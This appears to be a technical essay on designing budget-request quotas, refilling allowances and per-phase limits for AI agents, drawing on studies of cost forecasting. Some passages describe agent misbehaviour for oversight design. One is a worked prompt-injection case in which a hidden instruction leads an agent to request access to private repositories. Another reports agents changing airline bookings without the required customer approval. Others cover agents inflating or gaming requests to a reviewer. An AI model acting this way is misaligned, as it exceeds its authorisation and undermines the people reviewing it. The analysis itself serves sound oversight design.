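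The first request is the cleanest measure of how much agents inflate their requests. An agent with a hidden quota can't yet know about it, so its first request should be the same size on average as with no quota. If the first request is larger when the quota is announced, the increase comes from knowing the limit. The test should also record the ratio of the total amount requested to the amount used. Agents can lower that ratio by spending money they don't need to spend, so the designer should compare their spending with what the same tasks cost without a quota.

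The designer can calculate what a sensible agent would do if the tasks have a known spread of costs and the agent sees records of similar ones. For the earlier task with an average remaining cost of $10 and a 95% chance of finishing, the figures are:

| Announced quota | First request | Amount granted for each dollar used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $3.20 |
| 2 | $10.70 | $1.80 |
| 3 | $6.40 | $1.50 |
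| 6 | $2.90 | $1.20 |

An agent may ask for more than this because it misjudges the cost, so the test should also record the agent's own forecast. *BAGEN* uses a suitable format, in which the agent gives a low and a high estimate of what it still needs, or answers that it cannot finish within the limit. If announcing a quota raises the request but not the estimates, the agent is adding a margin to the cost it expects.

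To measure bundling, the designer can build several separate needs into each task, including one that isn't worth the budget it would use and one that arises only some of the time. The test would then show whether agents add the low-value need to a request for something necessary, and whether they ask for the uncertain one in advance. It should record both the needs per request and the total needs requested per task. In the customer-service experiment, a cap of one raised the number of needs per request but cut the total per task by two thirds. A quota also removes later requests, which may have differed from first requests anyway, and comparing only first requests would avoid this problem.

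Inflation should be judged together with the share of tasks finished. Suppose an agent asks for $5 at a time and has a hidden quota of two requests. It can get only $10, enough to finish 63% of the example tasks. If it learns of the quota and asks for $10.70 and then $19.20, it will finish 95%. An agent that keeps asking for $5 after learning of the quota would show no inflation, but it would still finish only 63%.

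To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unfinished tasks from 5% to 14%, at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 160 independent tasks per condition. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430. A run with a hidden quota is the same as a run without one until the first refusal, so the designer could save each unlimited run just before its second, third, fourth and seventh requests and restart it from there with a refusal, instead of repeating the whole task.

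## Setting the number of requests when a task's cost is uncertain

A designer who can put a price on a review and on an idle dollar can calculate how many requests to allow. In the earlier example, the rest of the task costs $10 on average, and a 95% chance of finishing takes a cover of about $30. Suppose each review takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time, and each dollar left idle costs the company 50 cents because other work had to wait for it. With equal requests, the expected costs per task are:

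| Equal requests allowed | Cost of reviews | Cost of idle budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $10.23 | $12.2 |
| 2 | $2.45 | $4.41 | $6.9 |
| 3 | $3.01 | $2.76 | $5.8 |
| 4 | $3.60 | $2.00 | $5.6 |
| 5 | $4.22 | $1.56 | $5.8 |
| 6 | $4.83 | $1.28 | $6.1 |

Four requests are best, but three or five cost only about 20 cents more. Allowing six adds about 50 cents per task, while allowing only two adds $1.26, so a designer who is unsure should favor the higher number.

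### When reviews or idle budget cost more

Only the ratio of the two prices affects the best number. Here a review costs four times as much as an idle dollar.

| Cost of a review ÷ cost of an idle dollar | Best number of equal requests |
|---|---|
| Above 52 | 1 |
| 11.8 to 52 | 2 |
| 5.1 to 11.8 | 3 |
| 2.8 to 5.1 | 4 |
| 1.8 to 2.8 | 5 |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | 6 |

If a review costs $8 instead of $2, the ratio rises to 16 and the best number of requests falls to two. If an idle dollar costs $1, the ratio falls to 2 and the best number rises to five. If an idle dollar costs only one cent, the daily cost in the stock-order example, one request is enough. Staged payment and reclaimed budget reduce the cost of idle dollars, so a company that uses them can set a tighter quota.

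The prices also give the best size for a request. An agent that had unlimited requests and bore both costs itself would ask each time for *x* times the average cost, where

e^*x* − 1 − *x* = *r* / (*h* × *m*)

Here *r* is the cost of a review, *h* the cost of an idle dollar and *m* the average cost of the task. In the example, the right-hand side is 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4, which gives *x* ≈ 0.78 and requests of about $7.80. Dividing the $30 cover by $7.80 gives 3.8, so the agent needs four requests. A 99% chance of finishing requires a cover of $46, or six requests. A stricter standard therefore calls for more requests of about the same size.

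### When the forecast is too low

All of this depends on knowing the average cost. If the task really costs $20 on average instead of $10, a cover of $30 finishes only 1 − e^(−30/20) = 78% of tasks instead of 95%. More generally, a cover designed for 95% finishes a share of

1 − 0.05^(forecast average / true average)

If the true average is three times the forecast, that share drops to 63%.

If the true average cost is $20, spending on unfinished tasks rises from $1.50 to $6.70 per task, or 43% of total spending. To restore the 95% chance of finishing, the company would have to allow eight requests of $7.50 instead of four, for a total of $60.

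Forecasting too high does much less harm than forecasting too low. If the true average is $5, the same four requests finish nearly every task and leave an average of $4.60 idle, compared with $4.00 when the forecast is right. The agent rarely makes the later requests, so most of the extra budget they allow is never granted. A designer who is unsure which of two forecasts to use should set the quota by the higher one.

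One task isn't enough to tell which cost forecast was right. The first two grants run out in 22% of tasks if the average cost is $10 and in 47% if it is $20, so an agent that has used up both has only slight reason to expect a higher cost.

### A few very expensive tasks

Costs in practice vary more than in the exponential example. In *TraceLab* (2026), which measures how people's coding agents use language models, a working session cost $9.70 on average but only $0.61 at the median, and one session in a hundred cost more than $178. In an exponential distribution with the same average, the median would be $6.70, and one session in a hundred would cost more than $45.

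A lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, can match both the average and the median cost of those sessions. It slightly understates the cost of the most expensive ones, putting the 99th percentile at about $145. Under this curve, $30 is still enough to finish 95% of sessions, as in the exponential example. But the other 5% need another $120 on average, compared with $10 in the exponential example. One more request of $7.50 would finish only 18% of them, rather than 53%.

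Rare, costly tasks also make the forecast less reliable. A designer who looks at 20 past sessions has a 36% chance of seeing none from the most expensive 5%. The other 95% average less than $2.50, so a designer who saw only those would set the quota as if the work cost about a quarter of its true average. In the software tasks that Bai and colleagues studied, the problems with the highest token costs varied most from run to run.

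Some of the runs that use the most tokens would fail however large their budget. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports one combination of a model and the software that runs it in which the top 5% of runs by token use consumed about 83% of the tokens spent on software tasks. Almost all of that combination's tokens went to failed attempts. Allowing enough budget for the largest tasks can therefore mean spending most of it on failures, unless somebody checks the agent's progress before releasing more.

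### How well agents forecast their own costs

If agents could predict their own costs, the designer could rely on their estimates and allow few requests. *BAGEN* tested how well five models could do this: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The researchers recorded each model carrying out a task, then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model for a low and a high estimate of what it still needed, unless it judged the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the cost of estimating separate from the cost of the task.

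The last column shows how often the true figure fell within the model's range, counting only runs that went on to succeed.

| Task | What the agent does | Budget | Ranges that held the true figure, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Pushes boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 9% to 46% |
| Search-R1 | Answers questions that need several linked facts | 3,500 tokens | 0% to 37% |
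| SWE-bench | Fixes reported faults in real software | Tokens, over at most 160 turns | 7% to 44% |
| Warehouse | Runs a manufacturer's stock and credit for 24 weeks | Dollars, weeks and storage space | 17% to 50% |

Even the best ranges missed about half the time. In all 20 combinations of model and task, *BAGEN* found more estimates that were too low than too high, at every stage of the run. Within a given type of task, weaker models gave more optimistic estimates.

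Models' skill at the task only weakly predicted their skill at forecasting its cost (the correlation was about 0.35). Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, at 76%, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will give better cost estimates.

In runs that eventually failed, the models also still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their judgement changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent like this would use most of its budget requests on a task it can't complete before recognising that a larger budget wouldn't help.

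Late warnings are still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A reviewer could ask for the same judgement with every budget request.

Training improved cost forecasts unevenly across tasks. In Sokoban, training a small model to forecast its costs raised the share of its predicted ranges that contained the true cost from 10.5% to 47%. The same method reached 57% on search questions and 79% on warehouse costs but 0% on software repair. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so an agent's record on one kind of work is a poor guide to its forecasts on another. In the warehouse task, projecting the average spending per turn forward was often as accurate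 as the model's own estimate of the dollar cost, and a reviewer can do that calculation without asking the agent.

Estimates become more reliable once work is under way. In tests reported in *TokenCast*, agents gave ranges meant to contain the true token use 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 53% of the time at the start of a task and 77% after the agent had completed some of its calls. The paper's separate forecasting program reached 82% and 91% at the same two points. At the start, it was on average slightly less accurate than the best alternative method, and its advantage came from updating during the run. A quota should therefore leave the agent at least one request for later in the task, when it knows more.

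Forecasting a task's cost also costs money. Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the software before estimating, and for most models this cost less than half as much as the task itself. For GPT-5.2 it cost under 6% as much, which would be less than 60 cents on a $10 task, but for two older Claude models it cost more than twice as much as the task.

### Too few tokens but too much time

Agents can overestimate how long a task will take them, even if they underestimate other costs. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three newer models to predict how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs without a time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time and typically off by a factor of 3.8. The figures were 66% and 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra, and 63% and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

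*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found the same bias in older models on 68 mostly short tasks. At the median, GPT-5 estimated 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o estimated 3.6 times. Garikaparthi noticed that the models gave durations that would suit a person, such as minutes for work that took them seconds. Two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

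Token use, by contrast, probably exceeds estimates because an agent sends its whole record back to the model at every step. In *TraceLab*, this rereading made up almost 60% of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that the underestimates were most pronounced for the tokens a model reads, which suggests that agents don't allow enough for rereading.

An agent with separate budgets for hours and tokens may ask for too many hours and too few tokens. The designer could allow more requests for tokens than for hours, or scale each estimate by the agent's past error. Scaling works best when the error is consistent, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, which overestimated the time it needed by a factor of about three on both short and long tasks.

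### Asking for too little early on

Underestimating a task's cost does the most damage when the agent discovers the error with few requests left. Suppose an agent with four requests believes the rest of the task will cost $5 on average, when the true average is $10. It plans to cover costs of up to $15, so it asks for $3.75 at a time. If it never notices the mistake, it finishes 78% of tasks.

If the agent notices after two requests, it has received $7.50 and can ask for the missing $22.50 in the other two. Its chance of finishing returns to 95%, but the later requests are much larger than they needed to be. If the company also caps each request at $7.50, the agent can get only $15 more and finishes 89% of tasks. Noticing after three requests lowers that to 85%.

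A cap on the size of each request can prevent an agent that underestimates a task's cost from recovering, even if the cap does no harm to an agent with an accurate forecast. The designer can avoid this by allowing a larger amount on the last request or by allowing one more request. A reviewer who notices that an estimate is low can also grant more than the agent asked for, which leaves a little budget unused but saves a request.

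### When a tight budget leaves almost nothing finished

Some tasks need a minimum budget, below which an agent finishes almost nothing. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) gave agents an empty template and a specification for a power converter, a device that changes one form of electricity into another. The agents had to build a working simulation of the converter. A separate program checked each result, including under operating conditions the agent hadn't seen. The agents ran on a small computer in the laboratory and couldn't ask for more budget.

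With a budget of 115,000 output tokens (the tokens the model writes), the main model passed 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of those runs, it used up its budget before building anything and handed in the empty template unchanged. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62 runs.

| Output-token budget | Runs passed | Output tokens spent per finished model | Time per finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115,000 | 1 of 48 | 5.4 million | about 70 hours |
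| 230,000 | 32 of 62 | 0.4 million | 5.2 hours |

The larger budget was far cheaper per finished model, because the smaller one funded 47 failures for every success. Halving the cover from $30 to $15 in the exponential example lowers the share of finished tasks from 95% to 78%, but halving the budget here lowered it from 52% to 2%. The agents had to read files and libraries before their first edit, so very few tasks were cheap, and most of a small budget went to this preparation.

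Stating a token limit did not have the same effect as enforcing it. Li and colleagues ran two of the tasks with instructions that still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens, while the program allowed 230,000. All four runs passed, compared with one of eight when the program enforced the 115,000-token limit.

The minimum also depends on the model. A stronger cloud model passed all 12 runs on three of the construction tasks with a budget of 115,000 tokens, and used at most half of that budget. A company that switches to a weaker model may therefore need to raise the starting budget before it considers the quota. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the success rate on a few runs at two different budgets. If the rate is much higher at the larger budget, a quota that keeps agents near the smaller one will waste most of the tokens they use.

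### What happens when the requests run out

An agent that has used its last request can stop, hand over what it has done, or ask for an exception.

Stopping is the simplest rule to enforce. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a program that sets aside the most a reply could cost before each call to the model. After the reply arrives, the program records the actual cost and returns the rest to the budget. It stops before any call that it might not be able to afford. This prevents overspending, but the agent may have to stop in the middle of a step.

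Pausing leaves the owner more options. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. When a session reaches the cap, it goes idle with its files and conversation intact. The agent resumes where it left off once the owner raises the cap or, according to Anthropic's documentation, removes it. A pause does little harm if nobody is waiting for the result, and it avoids paying twice for the same preparation.

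Handing over partial work makes sense only when the finished part is useful on its own. Correcting the postcodes in half the company's addresses is useful, but a database switch-over that stops halfway may be worse than not starting. The agent also needs some budget left to record what it has done. Reserving $1 of the $30 for this lowers the chance of finishing only from 95% to 94.5%.

A running count of the remaining budget helps an agent stop in time. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes such a countdown, which lets the model set priorities and finish gracefully. Li and colleagues tested a similar notice on two of their construction tasks. It didn't significantly change the number of passes, but runs that hit the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16. The notice also eliminated cases where a run hit the cap with a passing model already saved, which had happened four times without it. Since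 agents are slow to recognise failure, the handover should begin at a set level of spending, not when the agent decides it can't finish.

### When an exceptional request is worth granting

In the exponential example, a task that has used all the budget its quota allows still needs $10 more on average, the same as at the start. Another request of $7.50 would have a 53% chance of finishing the task and would cost about $8.40 on average, including the money spent, the review and the idle budget. The company should grant it if finishing is worth more than $16. The same reasoning applies to a sixth request and a seventh. If the forecast is right and the agent is making progress, reaching the quota is a poor reason to stop the task.

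When a task runs out of requests, that is evidence that its cost forecast was too low. If average costs of $10 and $20 seemed equally likely beforehand, spending $30 without finishing raises the probability that the average is $20 to 82%. The rest of the task should then cost about $18, so an exception the size of an ordinary request will often be too small.

| After four requests of $7.50 | Unfinished tasks if the average is $10 | Unfinished tasks if the average is $20 |
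|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5% | 22% |
| One exception of $7.50 | 2.4% | 15% |
| One exception of $30 | 0.3% | 5% |

The larger exception adds only $1 of idle budget per task when the forecast is right and $3.20 when it is wrong, because most tasks never need it. That is a small cost for protection against a bad forecast, provided the reviewer checks that the agent isn't stuck. The agent should have to explain what it has finished since the last grant and why its earlier estimate was wrong. Any further exception should require a new plan for the task, since the remaining cost could be $120 or more under the lognormal curve.

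### When exceptions become routine

Exceptions add little work for reviewers as long as few tasks need them. If the forecast is correct, approving every further request of $7.50 adds 0.1 reviews per task. If the true average cost is $20, it adds 0.7, and the reviewer does nearly as much work as the agent can create.

More importantly, an agent that expects the reviewer to approve every exception has no reason to save its requests, so it can go back to asking for a few dollars at a time. The quota then no longer limits the number of reviews or the agent's chances to persuade the reviewer. At the 5% error rate used earlier, with independent tries, adding four exceptions to four requests raises the chance of at least one wrong approval from 19% to 34%.

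Sending exceptions to a different person helps because an agent then can't treat them as ordinary requests that just require a longer form. But that person will know less about the task, and will face the same pressure if exceptions arrive every day.

The designer can tell whether the quota is too tight by counting the tasks that exhaust it. If the forecast is right, about 5% of tasks should use all four requests, and the chance that six or more of 40 similar tasks do so is only 1.4%. If the true average cost is $20, that chance is 91%. A designer who sees six should therefore recalculate the cover and raise the quota or the size of each request. Approving exceptions one by one would let the same tasks finish, but the wrong forecast would still apply to the next 40.

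## Fixed, refilling and per-phase allowances compared

A designer who allows an agent nine budget requests for a task must also decide when the agent can use them. The agent could have all nine from the start, three for each of three stages, or a few at first and another every day. Even when the total is the same, the schedule affects when the agent runs short of requests.

A fixed quota gives the agent all its requests at the start, and it may use them at any time during the task. A per-phase limit sets a separate quota for each phase, and unused requests either lapse when the phase ends or carry over to the next.

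A refilling allowance has a capacity *B* and a refill rate *r*. The agent starts with *B* requests and gains *r* per day, but can never hold more than *B*. It may ask whenever it has at least one whole request, and each ask uses one. Network engineers limit internet traffic in the same way. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate. A sender must take one token from the bucket for every packet of data.

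### How many requests a refilling allowance permits

In any period of *T* days, the agent can make at most *B* + *rT* requests. The allowance contains at most *B* requests at the start of the period and grows by at most *rT* during it. Since the allowance can never fall below zero, the agent can't use more than that total.

Suppose the capacity is four and the agent regains one request every three days. An agent that asks once a day has 4 requests available just before it asks on day 0, then 3⅓, 2⅔, 2 and 1⅓ on the next four days. On day 5 it has only ⅔ and must wait. The bound for those five days is 4 + 5/3 = 5.67, so the agent could make at most five requests.

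The capacity should match the largest group of needs likely to arise together, and the rate should exceed the average number of needs per day. A high rate can't make up for a small capacity. An agent that asks for nothing all month can still make only four requests when six needs arise at once, and it has to wait six days to make the sixth request.

If a quota of six requests a day resets at midnight, an agent can make twelve requests within a few minutes, six just before midnight and six just after. A refilling allowance with a capacity of six and a rate of six a day permits only six in those few minutes, but it still permits twelve over a full day. If the designer wants no 24-hour period to contain more than six requests, the capacity and the daily rate must add up to six or less. For example, both could be three, or the capacity could be one and the rate five, which allows more requests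 in the long run but no bursts.

The same sum gives the most requests a reviewer could receive in a day. If forty agents each have a capacity of three requests and regain one a day, the reviewer will receive at most 40 requests a day on average over the long run, but could receive 160 in one day. That happens only if all the agents start the day with full allowances and ask at the same time, for instance because a cloud provider has raised its prices.

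Two refilling allowances can apply at once. For example, one that holds two requests and refills at one an hour prevents many requests in quick succession, while one that holds six and refills at one a day limits the total. Together they permit up to three requests in an hour and seven in a day.

When a packet arrives and the bucket is empty, network engineers drop it, delay it, or send it on marked as lower priority. A company has the same three choices with a budget request that exceeds the allowance. Refusing it protects the reviewer most. Delaying it does little harm if the agent has other work to do, but it could make the migration agent miss the quiet period it needs for the switch-over. Marking it as lower priority lets the reviewer leave it until last, but they still have to read it.

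### How the cost of asking changes

When a refilling allowance is full, an agent loses very little by asking, because the allowance can't grow again until the agent uses a request. If only one request is left, using it may leave the agent with none when it badly needs one later.

A simple example shows the difference. Suppose the allowance holds at most three requests and regains one each morning, and the agent needs more budget at random times, once every two days on average. The agent makes an unnecessary request just after the morning refill. The table gives the chance that, because of this request, the allowance will be empty when a later need arises.

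| Requests available | Chance that an unnecessary request costs a later need its request | Cost if a need is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (full) | 4% | $0.77 |
| 2 | 16% | $3.26 |
| 1 | 49% | $9.85 |

If reviewing a request takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time, an agent with a full allowance has reason to send requests that aren't worth reading, because it will ask for anything it expects to bring in more than 77 cents. An agent with one request left will ask only for something worth almost $10, so it will wait, bundle its needs or inflate the request. A refilling allowance can therefore produce both needless and inflated requests from the same agent in the same week.

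A larger capacity makes the first problem worse and the second one rarer. The designer can discourage needless requests without changing the capacity by telling the agent what a review costs and instructing it to request only things worth more. This works only if the agent follows the instruction.

Refilling by the clock also favours a stuck agent, because it regains requests while making no progress. If nobody is waiting for the result, the agent loses nothing by waiting. The designer can avoid this by adding requests when the agent completes a piece of work instead of when a day has passed, which makes the allowance similar to a per-phase limit.

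### Nine requests over three phases

Suppose a task has three phases, each producing two separate needs on average. The number of needs in a phase follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a steady average rate. The company allows nine requests in all, 50% more than the six needs it expects.

With three requests per phase, the agent can ask for every need separately only if no phase produces more than three. The probability for one phase is

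e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) = 0.857

and for all three it is 0.857³ = 0.63. If the agent may use all nine requests at any time, only the total matters. The total follows a Poisson distribution with an average of six, and the chance that it is nine or less is 92%.

Carrying unused requests over gives a result in between. The agent stays within its allowance if it has no more than three needs in the first phase, six in the first two, and nine in all three. The combinations that meet all three conditions add up to 79%.

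| Rule | Most requests possible in phases 1, 2 and 3 | Chance that every need gets its own request |
|---|---|---|
| Three per phase, unused requests lapse | 3, 3, 3 | 63% |
| Three per phase, at most one carries over | 3, 4, 4 | 75% |
| Three per phase, at most two carry over | 3, 5, 5 | 78% |
| Three per phase, all carry over | 3, 6, 9 | 79% |
| Nine for the whole task | 9, 9, 9 | 92% |

Letting one unused request carry over brings three quarters of the gain from letting all of them carry over, and still limits the agent to four requests in a phase. A company that wants per-phase limits therefore has little reason to let every unused request lapse.

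The strict rule is less harmful than you might infer from the 63% figure, because it usually leaves only one or two needs without their own request. On average, the agent has to include 0.65 of the six needs in another request or drop them. That average falls to 0.37 if all unused requests carry over, and to 0.16 if the agent has nine requests for the whole task.

A higher per-phase limit can make up the difference. Allowing four requests per phase raises the chance from 63% to 85%, or to 94% if unused requests carry over. Allowing five raises it to 95% even if unused requests lapse. The reviewer reads only slightly more in an ordinary task, because the agent still has about six needs. But an agent that makes every request it can will send twelve with a limit of four, or fifteen with a limit of five, instead of nine.

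### What a per-phase limit protects

The example favours the fixed quota because it assumes that the designer knows the average number of needs and that a hard first phase is just bad luck. Suppose instead that copying the database is much harder than expected and produces six needs on average, while the later phases still produce two each.

| Rule | Every need in phase 1 gets its own request | Every need in phase 3 gets its own request |
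|---|---|---|
| Nine for the whole task | 92% | 50% |
| Three per phase, all carry over | 15% | 94% |
| Three per phase, unused requests lapse | 15% | 86% |

The fixed quota gives the agent enough requests for the hard phase but often leaves none for the last one. Per-phase limits reserve requests for the last phase, often at the expense of the hard one. The better choice depends on what happens when a task runs short. A migration that stalls during copying leaves the old database in use, but one that stalls halfway through the switch-over may leave the company with no working database. Protecting the last phase of a migration is therefore worthwhile, even if the agent has to bundle its needs into fewer requests during copying.

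A per-phase limit also restricts an agent that has gone wrong. If all nine requests are available from the start, an agent stuck in the first phase can use them all before anyone looks at its work. At the 5% error rate used earlier, nine independent requests give the agent a 37% chance of at least one wrong approval, compared with 14% for three.

This protection depends on someone checking the first phase before the agent receives the second phase's requests. In the three-phase example, the reviewer handles about six requests per task, and the two checks between phases add a third to that work. The checks can also replace some requests, since the reviewer can use them to adjust the next phase's quota. A company that releases money in stages may already need such checks.

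The agent must not be able to declare a phase finished on its own, or it could get three more requests whenever it ran out. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that can enforce this restriction. A developer defines the states a task can be in and the tools allowed in each. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state. When a decision is reserved for a person, the agent can request it, but only the person's answer moves the task to the next state.

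Sikaroudi tested the approach on airline customer service, where the agent needs an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Simulated customers pressed the agent to proceed without asking. Agents that had the rule only in their instructions made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents using the library made none, but this was guaranteed because the library and the scoring used the same keyword test for a "yes". The other agents' failures are the useful evidence, because a phase boundary that exists only in an agent's instructions could fail in the same way.

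*Concordat* gives the agent one budget for the whole session. Sikaroudi names separate limits for each phase as a possible extension.

### Requests that lapse

When unused requests expire, an agent loses nothing by using one just before the deadline. Professional tennis has limited requests this way since 2006, when tournaments began letting players challenge line calls and have a camera system check them. In most of the tournaments studied in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012), each player had two challenges per set. Only failed challenges counted against the limit, and unused ones didn't carry over to the next set.

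Abramitzky and colleagues derive when a player should challenge. Let *q* be the chance of success, *V* the value of reversing the call, and *O* the value of keeping one more challenge for later in the set. Challenging is worthwhile if

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *O*

As the set nears its end, *O* falls towards zero and weaker challenges become worthwhile. Success rates fell accordingly in 2,008 challenges by male professionals, from 40.5% early in a set to 34.9% late in it and 26.5% in tiebreaks, which decide a tied set and give each player one extra challenge. Late points also tend to matter more, which would by itself make players readier to challenge, but in the regressions both the importance of the point and the value of a saved challenge affected the decision. Players challenged slightly too rarely, yet gained 97% of what they would have with perfect timing.

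Major League Baseball shows the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2026, each team could challenge the umpire's ball and strike calls until two of its challenges had failed or the game ended. According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, teams made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings over the season, and 61% succeeded. In the ninth inning, usually the last, they made 1,366, and only 40% succeeded. The number rose even though many games end halfway through the ninth inning and some teams had no challenges left by then.

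Weak spending does more harm than a weak challenge, which delays a tennis match or baseball game by about half a minute. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchases by the US federal government, whose agencies often lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the budget year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up almost 9% of the year's total. Information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings.

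The surge alone wouldn't prove waste, since a careful agency might save money for emergencies and then spend what remained on useful things, but the lower ratings make that explanation less convincing. Liebman and Mahoney also analyse the gains from letting agencies keep unused money for the next year, the equivalent of letting an agent carry over unused requests.

In the earlier example, an agent under a strict per-phase limit has an average of 1.2 of its three requests left at the end of each phase. If it used them all, the reviewer would read nine requests per task instead of about five. An obvious use for the leftover requests is to ask for the next phase's budget before that phase begins. The agent knows least about the phase's costs at that point, so it will probably ask for a wide margin. Under a fixed quota, about three requests also go unused on average, but they expire at the end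 of the task, when the agent needs no more budget.

Language-model agents may be less inclined than officials to use up an allowance, since nobody cuts their allowance the next year if they don't. But some of the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested asked more questions after learning that they were allowed three, so the designer shouldn't assume that agents will leave spare requests unused. Letting one or two requests carry over reduces the pressure to use them up. A reviewer can also refuse to consider needs that belong to a later phase, provided that the refusal doesn't use up a request.

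### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues describe an earlier access-control scheme that gave employees a budget for using sensitive permissions and cancelled what was left at the end of each round. Its designers also worried that people might spend the whole budget just before the round ended. Parkinson and colleagues' own proposal for AI agents, elastic least privilege, refills the budget continuously, so there is no deadline. An agent with a full budget still has some incentive to spend, because it loses whatever it would have regained, but this loss is spread over time instead of concentrated at the end of a round.

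The proposal concerns permissions, such as the right to change the code in a repository (a project's store of files). The agent starts with a few and borrows others for a limited time. Every minute it holds a borrowed permission uses up some of its budget. More powerful permissions use it up faster, as do combinations close to a forbidden one. In the worked example, the budget holds up to 600 units and regains five a minute. When it reaches zero, the agent loses every permission it has borrowed.

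In the example, a coding agent has to repair a program that no longer builds. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent first borrows only read access and spends six minutes finding the fault. It then asks for write access as well, at a combined rate of 14 units a minute instead of 12 because this is a repeated request. After another six minutes it returns both permissions, having used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the outset would have used 20 × 12 = 240.

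The agent saves 147 units here by asking for the two permissions separately, whereas a request quota would encourage it to ask for both at once to save a request. Charging an agent for what it holds and for how long encourages it to ask later and for less. A company could apply the same idea to budget requests by charging the agent's allowance for granted money it hasn't yet spent. An agent can avoid the charge on a permission by handing it back, but it could avoid the charge on unspent money by spending needlessly, as with any penalty on idle budget.

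The surcharge for repeated requests works as a softer kind of quota. Each request, even a refused one, adds 0.25 to the multiplier on later charges, and that addition halves every 30 minutes. Suppose a budget request normally used one unit of a nine-unit allowance that doesn't refill. Five requests in a rapid burst would use 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2 units, leaving too little for a sixth. If the agent waited half an hour between requests, it could make seven, and if it spread them over several days, it could make all nine. The surcharge therefore mainly restricts an agent that keeps rewording a refused request.

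On its own, the surcharge would also encourage bundling. Five needs in a single request would use one unit, while the same five requested separately in quick succession would use 7.5. The permission scheme largely avoids this because it charges at least as much for a combination of permissions as for its parts. A scheme for budget requests would also have to charge for each need or each dollar.

When an agent asks for something that the rules allow but its budget can't cover, the system passes the request to the agent's owner instead of refusing it, and adds any further requests to the same message. In the second part of the worked example, the agent is summarising public reports of faults in a program when it reads a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code. It asks for access to one private repository a minute. The multiplier rises from 1.16 at the first request to 2.97 at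 the eighth, and the agent's budget can't cover the ninth. The owner then sees one request for 22 private repositories, which is plainly out of place for an agent summarising fault reports, whereas 22 separate prompts would each have looked much more ordinary.

Bundling helps the reviewer here because the system does it and the combined list shows a pattern that is hard to see in single requests. But the owner still has to notice the pattern. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how often owners would approve a malicious list, and propose user studies that compare combined requests with individual ones. They also propose that the system write the explanation from its own records, since the hidden instruction controls what the agent writes. For a budget request, the system could list earlier grants, amounts spent and refused requests, and the agent would write only the reason for the new need.

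The figures of 93, 240 and 22 come from a short simulation with settings that Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. They have not built the system, and they note that agents might ignore the prices or save units at the expense of finishing the task. A hijacked agent could also deliberately spend the budget to block legitimate work. In the example, a separate rule that no payment can override stopped the theft of the code by preventing the agent from publishing anything after it had read private files. The budget only limited the agent's reading to eight repositories, for at most 18 minutes each.

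### One allowance for all sub-agents

Any of these limits fails if every new agent receives its own allowance. If a main agent with nine requests starts four sub-agents with nine each, the total for the task rises from nine to 45. Likewise, five agents that each have a refilling allowance with capacity *B* and rate *r* can together make as many requests as one agent with capacity 5*B* and rate 5*r*.

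*Concordat* prevents this for tokens, tool calls and dollars by splitting the budget. When one agent hands work to another, the library takes the second agent's share out of the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same amount twice. The second agent must have a limit on any resource that is limited for the first. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could have gained five units by giving a sub-agent minus five. Sikaroudi fixed the error in the next version. A company could split a quota of requests in the same way.

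Splitting a quota among sub-agents has the same disadvantage as a strict per-phase limit. If three sub-agents work at the same time and each has two needs on average, giving each of them three requests is enough to request every need separately 63% of the time, while a shared quota of nine is enough 92% of the time. Returning unused requests helps if the sub-agents work one after another. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, a parent lends part of its allowance to each new agent and gets the loan back when that agent retires. The system refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left.

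A shared quota needs a reliable count. If two sub-agents check the count at the same moment, both may see one request left and use it. Khan found this kind of error, in which parallel agents overspend a common budget, in 11 of the catalogued incidents. In a test that reproduced it, an unprotected shared counter exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, while a counter that let only one agent at a time check and deduct never exceeded its limit.

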